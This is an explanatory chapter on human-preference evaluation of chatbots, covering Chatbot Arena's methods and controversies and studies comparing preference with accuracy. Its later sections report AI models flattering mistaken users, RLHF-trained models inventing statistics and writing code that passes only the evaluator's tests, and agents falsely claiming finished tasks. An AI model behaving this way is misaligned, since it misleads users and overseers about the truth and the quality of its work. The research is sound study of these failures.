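Two workers judged each conversation at each of three lengths, which makes six judgements per conversation and 240 for 40 conversations. Many of these would be correlated. Deriu and colleagues estimate that a comparison takes 16 minutes of work, based on 40 judgements of 24 seconds each. If all 40 conversations need six judgements each, the comparison takes about 96 minutes.

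A stable ranking may still disagree with other evaluations. The Hugging Face model from the ConvAI2 competition lost to a baseline system 77% of the time in this experiment, although it had done much better than that baseline in the competition. The Hugging Face model's conversations with itself degenerated in the ACUTE-Eval experiments, so it may do badly when no person takes part.

### Choosing informative messages

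Some messages reveal differences between chatbots better than others, so researchers can compare chatbots with fewer votes by choosing those messages. Sedoc and Ungar chose messages with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the usefulness of exam questions at the same time. A question that every student answers correctly doesn't help rank them, and neither does one they answer at random.

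In their version, the test questions are messages, and the "ability" is the difference in quality between two chatbots. Three workers compare the chatbots' replies to each message. The score is the number of votes for chatbot B minus the number for chatbot A, so it ranges from −3 to 3. The probability that the score is at least c is:

P(score ≥ c) = σ[α(θ − b_c)]

The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the AlpacaEval length correction. θ is B's advantage over A, and b_c is the advantage at which a score of at least c has a 50% probability. The discrimination, α, is how strongly the result depends on the difference in quality. If b_c is 0 and B's advantage is 1, a message with a discrimination of 2 gives B a score of at least c 88% of the time, and one with a discrimination of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. If B's advantage is −1, the figures are 12% and 38%. The message with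 the higher discrimination is therefore much better at showing which chatbot is stronger.

Sedoc and Ungar tested the method on 20 comparisons of chatbots and human writers, using 200 messages. They used 19 of the comparisons to choose the most informative messages, then used those messages to measure the twentieth. The 100 most informative messages gave the same standard error as all 200, while 100 random messages gave a clearly larger error. On another collection, they could reduce 1,000 messages to 150 with almost no loss of accuracy.

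The messages also had to suit the chatbots being compared. "My name is david. what is my name?" can separate weak chatbots, but two good ones will both answer it correctly, so a harder question such as "What is the purpose of being intelligent?" is more useful for comparing them. A message like "Not really" doesn't help compare any chatbots, because nobody can tell what a good reply would be without the earlier conversation. Very similar messages also add little. The set contained the same question with the names David and John, and the researchers averaged the scores of such messages to avoid counting them as independent evidence.

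Finding the informative messages takes many votes. Twenty comparisons, each with 200 messages and three workers per message, require about 12,000 votes, so the method is worthwhile only for a team that will reuse the messages in many later comparisons. The team also has to keep updating its selection, because messages that distinguished the chatbots of 2020 may not distinguish better ones.

Selecting messages also changes what the win rate measures. If two chatbots do equally well on most messages and differ only on a few difficult ones, a test using only difficult messages will show a large gap that users would seldom notice. The selected messages can help show which chatbot is better, but estimating how often users would prefer it requires a random sample of the messages they send.

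## Public voting on deployed chatbots

Paying raters limits most evaluations to a few hundred judgements. Chatbot Arena avoids this cost by giving visitors free access to many chatbots and asking them to vote on the answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now Arena, a company whose chat leaderboard covered 9.2 million votes by November 2026. With that many votes, Arena can measure very small differences in voters' preferences. But more votes can't correct biases in who votes, what voters ask or which models developers submit.

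### From a prompt to a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among Arena's voters, describes the voting procedure. A visitor types a message and sees answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one of them, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The website shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the models were anonymous when the visitor cast it.

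Arena's scores depend only on how models compare with each other, so they can't show whether voters have become stricter. If every model disappoints people more than it used to, more voters will choose "both are bad", but the ranking may stay the same.

Arena also has to decide which two models each visitor sees. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the website's founding paper, proposed favouring pairs whose win rates are still uncertain. They made the probability of drawing a pair proportional to:

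√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and v is how much the results vary. The difference is how much one more vote should reduce the uncertainty. If two pairs have the same v, a pair with 100 votes is about 32 times as likely to be drawn as one with 1,000. In a simulation based on real votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the pairs' win rates to a given precision, while random drawing needed 6,800. For the models' overall scores, the rule needed only about 5% fewer votes.

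Under its current, simpler policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena commits to giving public models roughly equal chances of selection, with adjustments for accuracy and visitors' experience. At least one model in every battle must be public.

Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, weighting each vote inversely to how often that pair of models is compared. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each vote on the more common pair counts a quarter as much, so frequently compared models don't dominate the result.

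Each score has a confidence interval. Arena calculated these intervals with the bootstrap until July 2025, but now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Chiang and colleagues chose a type of interval that remains valid even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe people's preferences exactly. The interval still covers only random variation in the votes, not bias from an unrepresentative set of voters or prompts.

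Finally, Arena ranks the models by score and gives each a rank spread, the range of places it could plausibly hold. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose whole interval lies above its own and adding one. For the worst possible rank, it counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In an invented example, three models have these scores:

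| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,510 | 1,505–1,515 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,504 | 1,500–1,508 | 1–2 |
| C | 1,495 | 1,491–1,499 | 3 |

Arena treats A and B as tied because their rank spreads overlap. This rule is cautious. Two scores 8 points apart with margins of ±5 have overlapping intervals, but their difference has a margin of error of only about ±7 if the errors are independent.

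### What people asked and how well they judged

By January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on 50 models. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. The researchers used a program to group prompts with similar meanings and found 600 groups, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions. The largest group contained only about 1% of the prompts.

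The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least about two-thirds must have consisted of a single message and answer. Most of the votes therefore give little information about longer conversations.

Some topics separated models much better than others. The researchers took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and the weaker Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured GPT-4 because the models are closely related, and 30 prompts per topic give only a rough estimate. But a difference this large means that a model's score depends partly on the mix of topics visitors ask about.

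To check the quality of the votes, the researchers sampled battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, spending three to five minutes on each pair and checking facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, which the researchers treat as evidence that the votes are good.

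The raw percentages overstate agreement because most votes went to GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama 2 13B, it won 81.2% of the visitors' votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two people who voted at random with these preferences would agree 74.6% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), but the visitors and this expert agreed only 72.8% of the time. The table applies the same correction for chance agreement to all the comparisons, assuming that every verdict named a winner.

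| Opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | Two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
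| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

With about 160 battles per opponent, each kappa is uncertain by 0.2 to 0.3 either way. Even allowing for this, the experiment gives only weak evidence that visitors and experts noticed the same strengths and faults in particular answers, though it does show that they chose the same overall winner. Visitors gave GPT-4 Turbo a smaller lead than the experts did, as some careless voting would produce.

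Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. A tendency to believe confident false statements consistently favours some models, so collecting more votes would not correct for it.

The researchers also expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. In Petrova and colleagues' study of 28 models, rankings differed noticeably between younger and older people, so these voters' preferences may not match those of chatbot users in general.

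### Reading a recent table

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 chat models. Some of their scores appear below, with the share of votes the top model should win against each of the others under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Model | Score | Expected win rate of Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 52.2% |
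| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 78.2% |

A visitor comparing the first two models would prefer the second almost half the time. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model more than 200 points behind the leader, should win about one vote in five against it. Many requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, and visitors sometimes vote carelessly or have unusual tastes.

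Scores at the top of the table are so close that newer models don't always rank above older ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena first listed in February 2026, scored 1,503, one point more than Claude Fable 5.2, which was released nine months later and cost more than three times as much per task. The near-tie suggests that visitors' ordinary requests rarely bring out the newer model's extra abilities, though a one-point difference is no evidence that Opus 4.6 is better.

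Arena presents this table as showing which model is best at everyday chat, but about a third of the votes (3.1 million of 9.2 million) fall under software and IT services, according to a filtered version of the table from the same day. Many people never discuss that subject with a chatbot. The top two models in that category were one point apart, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.1% for the higher-ranked model.

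The November overview has no margins of error, but an older table, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), shows how large they can be. It ranked 178 models using 52,096 votes. A Baidu model ranked first with a score of 1,503 ± 47, but it had only 179 votes, and its rank spread was 1 to 38. A Google model in third place had 1,111 votes and a margin of ±21.

The number of votes roughly determines these margins. For a model that wins about half its battles, the 95% margin is about 680/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That gives ±51 for 179 votes and ±20 for 1,111. Each model would need about 19,000 votes for Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon to exceed the margin of error of the difference. The total of 9.2 million votes doesn't show whether either model has that many, since it is spread over all 427 models and the earlier ones they replaced.

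### Style control

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the website, tried to separate the content of a model's answers from their style. Many users thought that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked too high and that Claude models ranked too low. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

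In ordinary scoring, only the difference in strength between the two models determines the probability that A wins. With style control, the probability is:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

As in the AlpacaEval length correction, σ converts the sum into a probability. β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. The program estimates the β and γ values together. Arena then ranks the models by β alone, so the ranking reflects which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

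The researchers measure each difference in proportion to the total. For length, they start with:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token gap scores 0.02 on this measure when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long. The researchers then rescale the features so that their effects are comparable.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling uses standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes against an answer from an equally strong model. This advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

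The table shows how several models' ranks changed. Some models were tied.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings. When the researchers controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. It fell to 0.031 when they also controlled for length, so length probably accounted for much of the apparent effect of lists.

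Regression cannot show whether voters are wrong to prefer longer answers. Suppose model A explains each step of a calculation and model B gives only the result. Visitors prefer A's longer answers because they can check the working. Now suppose A instead adds polite introductions and repeats its conclusions, and visitors prefer its answers because they look thorough. The votes and lengths could be identical in both cases, so the regression would subtract the same number of points from A, removing a real merit in the first case and a bias in the second.

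LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that explaining the reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials, in which researchers could add padding to some answers and useful detail to others and compare the effects directly. Without such trials, the original and style-controlled rankings measure different things, and a large gap between them suggests that style affects a model's position.

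How much style affects votes also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default on its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other influences. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles, and in May it began to count those votes. Visitors showed two new biases in these battles, favouring the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added both to the regression. Correcting for position is safe because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. The company effect is harder to interpret, because a model may actually continue a conversation better if a related model wrote the earlier replies.

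### Private tests before release

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. They examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They disclosed that several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

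The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in a sample of battles collected between January and March 2025. Meta tested another 16 on the image leaderboard. A developer could test many variants, see their scores privately and publish only the best score.

Choosing the highest score inflates it even if the variants are identical. In a simple simulation, a program gives every variant a true score of 1,200, adds a random error to each, keeps the highest result and repeats the process many times. With 1,000 votes, the random error has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and with 3,000 votes about 6. On average, the highest score exceeds the true one by:

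| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Real variants also differ in quality, which makes the gain larger. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each receives 1,000 votes. The top scorer of ten will be about 35 points above the average variant. About 27 of these points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and 8 are luck. As new votes come in after release, the lead will shrink towards 27 points.

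This distinction explains much of the dispute about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated increase of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the variation between variants arbitrarily. It estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expected this to disappear with fresh votes. Arena's figure is close to the table's 14 points for luck alone. For ten variants to produce a 100-point increase, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems large for versions of one model.

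Arena also argued that a good test should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable for a developer's own purposes. But on a public leaderboard, a company that tests ten variants has an advantage over one that submits its first attempt, even if their models are equally good on average. The selected variant is also the one Arena's voters liked most, which may not be the best for other users.

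Singh and colleagues ran two small tests on the website. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. This was correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. In the second test, two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

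### Unequal access to data

Private tests give developers users' prompts as well as a score. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model and can use these prompts to train later models. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of Cohere's variants on Arena from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. A single model from either company took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that large companies happen to have several of them.

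The two sides also disagreed about the share of the data made up by open models, whose files anyone can download. Arena disputed a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the data and gave a figure of 40.9% for open models. Most of the difference comes from definitions. Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose developers had released the finished model but not everything used to make it. These total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

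To test whether Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model, not human voters, to judge answers to 500 fixed prompts. Singh and colleagues relied on the test's very high correlation with Arena's ranking, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show how visitors would vote on a model trained specifically for these prompts. The experiment makes an advantage on the real leaderboard plausible but doesn't measure its size.

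Singh and colleagues also criticised Arena for no longer showing some models to visitors, counting 205 of them although the official list contained only 47. Once a model is withdrawn, its score rests on battles against earlier opponents and on the prompts of that time. If people later ask harder questions, the old and new scores are no longer based on the same test.

Arena adopted some of the critics' proposals. It now publishes a list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. But Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) still allows developers to test several variants privately and withdraw them, which was the central objection of Singh and colleagues. They had asked Arena to publish every result and suggested a limit of three variants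 at a time.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place. Users who tried the public model were puzzled because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had submitted a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

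In a response that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to please human raters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules. Companies that release a score before the model must now confirm in writing that the version tested is identical to the one they will release.

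In November 2026 the public Maverick ranked 260th. Most of the models above it are newer, so its rank alone overstates the fall. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, both from early 2025, ranked 95th and 96th, and Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B ranked 252nd.

The original result came from genuine votes by visitors who preferred the customised version's answers. The ranking was misleading because readers assumed that it applied to the model they could download. The episode also shows how far a developer can raise a model's rank by training it to suit voters' taste, though part of the difference between the versions may have been a real improvement in conversation.

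### Rankings that depend on a few votes

When two models have almost the same score, removing a few dozen votes can reverse their order. Suppose each of the top two models in the software category has 20,000 votes and wins about half its battles. Removing one of the leader's wins lowers its score by about 0.017 points, so removing 58 wins would erase its one-point lead. That is 0.3% of the leader's votes and 0.002% of the 3.1 million votes in the category. Erasing a seven-point lead would require removing about 400 wins.

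The 58 votes must be specific ones, because removing 58 at random would take away about as many of the model's defeats as its wins and change almost nothing. The calculation matters when votes have a common source, such as a careless visitor who votes many times. In the ChatEval experiments, for example, a few workers' bad choices helped put a weak chatbot ahead of Blender.

The confidence intervals published in Chiang and colleagues' paper may be too narrow, because the formula treats every vote as an independent observation. Visitors cast an average of 2.7 votes each, and some cast far more.

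Anyone can vote on Arena, so people can try to manipulate the ranking. Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. Some visitors ask the models for their names, and Arena filters out these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. A model's style may also reveal its identity, and this is much harder to filter out. New models' rankings are the easiest to manipulate because these models have the fewest votes.

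Chiang and colleagues proposed a test for suspicious voters. It calculates how unusual each vote is compared with earlier votes on the same pair of models. It then combines the results for each person and flags anyone whose choices are too unusual to be chance. They tried it on 25 visitors with obviously meaningless behaviour, such as typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter setting, it flagged only 13 of the 25 abnormal visitors, along with one normal visitor. Someone who votes honestly most of the time would be even harder to detect.

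In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The filter should reduce careless and dishonest voting, but it may also remove sincere votes from people with unusual preferences.

### A company that ranks its customers

Arena began as a university project but now earns money from the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it started selling AI laboratories and other companies evaluations based on visitors' votes and conversations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

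LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena, when announcing its October funding round, said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI in real use. Arena's business model makes neutrality harder to guarantee. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, which gives it a financial reason to resist a strict limit on private variants. This is not evidence that a customer can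 buy a higher score.

LMArena published its scoring code in *Arena-Rank* and releases some of its votes, so outside researchers can verify the score calculation on that data. They can't see the results of private tests or recalculate the full leaderboard, because most of the votes remain unpublished.

The company is also relying less on votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records the main additions:

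- **June 2026:** Agent Mode, in which models carry out longer tasks. Its leaderboard uses signs of success or failure in visitors' behaviour, such as whether they download a file, repeat a request or express disapproval.
- **July 2026:** a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, and AutoEvals, which ranks models with automatic scores learned from millions of earlier votes.
- **October 2026:** the Alignment Index, which measures how often agents act without permission, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

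These measures can detect failures that a visitor comparing two answers would miss. They also require Arena to make more decisions about what counts as success. Until September 2026, for example, its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a visitor corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and one that was right the first time received no credit. In October, Arena also changed its score for handling command-line errors to use a language-model judge to detect failures, and many models' positions shifted.

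Like other learned metrics, AutoEvals can repeat past voters' mistakes, and developers may train models to exploit it. New human votes could reveal these problems, but only if Arena keeps collecting votes on the models it ranks automatically.

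## Preference compared with accuracy and benefit to users

Researchers test metrics, language-model judges and rating protocols against people's preferences, so they usually treat those preferences as correct. They can check the preferences themselves only when there is another way to tell which answer is better, such as a known fact, the result of running a program, or what happens to the user afterwards. Studies that do this have found that people miss many errors in confident answers and rate advice higher when it takes their side.

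### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured which faults lower people's ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, mostly from four language models. One group of online workers scored each text from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error.

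A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and false statements lowered it much less. This could mean that people care little about factual accuracy, or that they don't notice false statements.

Another experiment suggests that people often don't notice false statements. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as "cautious, defensive and uncertain" or authoritative and persuasive. Workers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts. The table shows how often the workers and the researchers found a false statement, excluding refusals.

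| Style | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers reported false statements a little over half as often as the researchers did in the cautious texts, but less than a tenth as often in the assertive texts. The researchers' figures come from only about 50 to 60 texts per style, so they don't prove that assertive texts contain more errors than cautious ones. The researchers also knew which result they expected. But neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 2% and 25% in the assertive texts.

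The workers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They were paid £0.60 to check two texts, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes checking both texts for every kind of error. If the pay encouraged workers to hurry, the instruction to look facts up would not have helped much.

Workers' general impressions of a text also affected their judgements of fact. When a text answered a different request from the one on the screen, workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more false statements in it, although the mismatch did not affect whether the statements were true.

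Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that workers rewarded the tone. Still, a developer who trains a chatbot on such scores may make it more assertive without making it more accurate.

### Flattering replies to mistaken users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some of it may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. Developers collect human raters' preferences between pairs of replies, train a preference model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly. Any liking for flattery among the raters can therefore pass into the chatbot.

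*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which workers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the workers' choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply they chose. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

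The researchers then tested direct choices between truth and flattery. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three replies to each prompt:

- a bare correction, written by a person
- a correction with an explanation
- a persuasive reply that agrees with the user

To make the flattering reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

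The preference model behind Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023, rated a flattering reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions tested. This comparison favours flattery because a bare correction gives no reasons and looks unhelpful beside a full answer. The preference model usually rated a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated flattery higher 45% of the time. The researchers defined these as the misconceptions Claude 2 was most likely to accept as true, so a lack of knowledge may explain part of this result.

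Five workers also compared each flattering reply with the explained correction, without access to the internet. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, and such a user would probably find the flattering reply more attractive. On the other hand, each flattering reply was selected as the most persuasive of 4,096, and few real chatbots choose their replies this way.

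### Agreement with users who are right

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three collections of human preferences. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. On 299 test replies, the model's judgements matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

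The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed with the user more than, as much as, or less than the other reply did. Community Alignment is a collection of choices by people in five countries.

| Collection | More | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable reply led the less agreeable one by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

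For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment, but 23 in Chatbot Arena. Arena's visitors therefore seem to have rewarded agreement most when the claims were invalid. Some groups contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. More agreeable replies may also have been better in other ways.

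Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Their results don't contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, who also found only a modest effect in the HH-RLHF dataset. A modest effect can still matter if training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data changes a model's behaviour.

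### Approval and correctness after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. The study used two tasks with known answers, and people judged answers to 250 questions for each task.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to decide within three minutes which answer was right, paying them $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

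In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. In an early trial, students had mostly tried a few simple cases, so the researchers rewarded the model in training whenever its program passed the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human approval.

For the reading task, one model was trained on judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. The table compares people's judgements of the models before and after training. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both times.

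| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Incorrect judgements | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Arena votes. When a model was trained on judgements of arguments, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

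The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. In the reading task, they invented statistics or quoted the passage selectively, and they contradicted themselves less often. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test, so its fault was easier to find.

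Later work has cast serious doubt on what caused these changes. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the figures from Wen and colleagues are no longer good evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

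The criticism is about the training, so it doesn't affect the finding that, even before any RLHF, people with limited time accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs. A preference study with similar time limits could miss a similar share of the chatbots' errors, whatever caused them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault of this kind got through OpenAI's tests in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained what had happened in two posts.

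According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

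- Offline tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style.

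OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively to it, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

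The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. When a model is trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, getting more of them in a test shows that the training worked, but the answers may not be any better.

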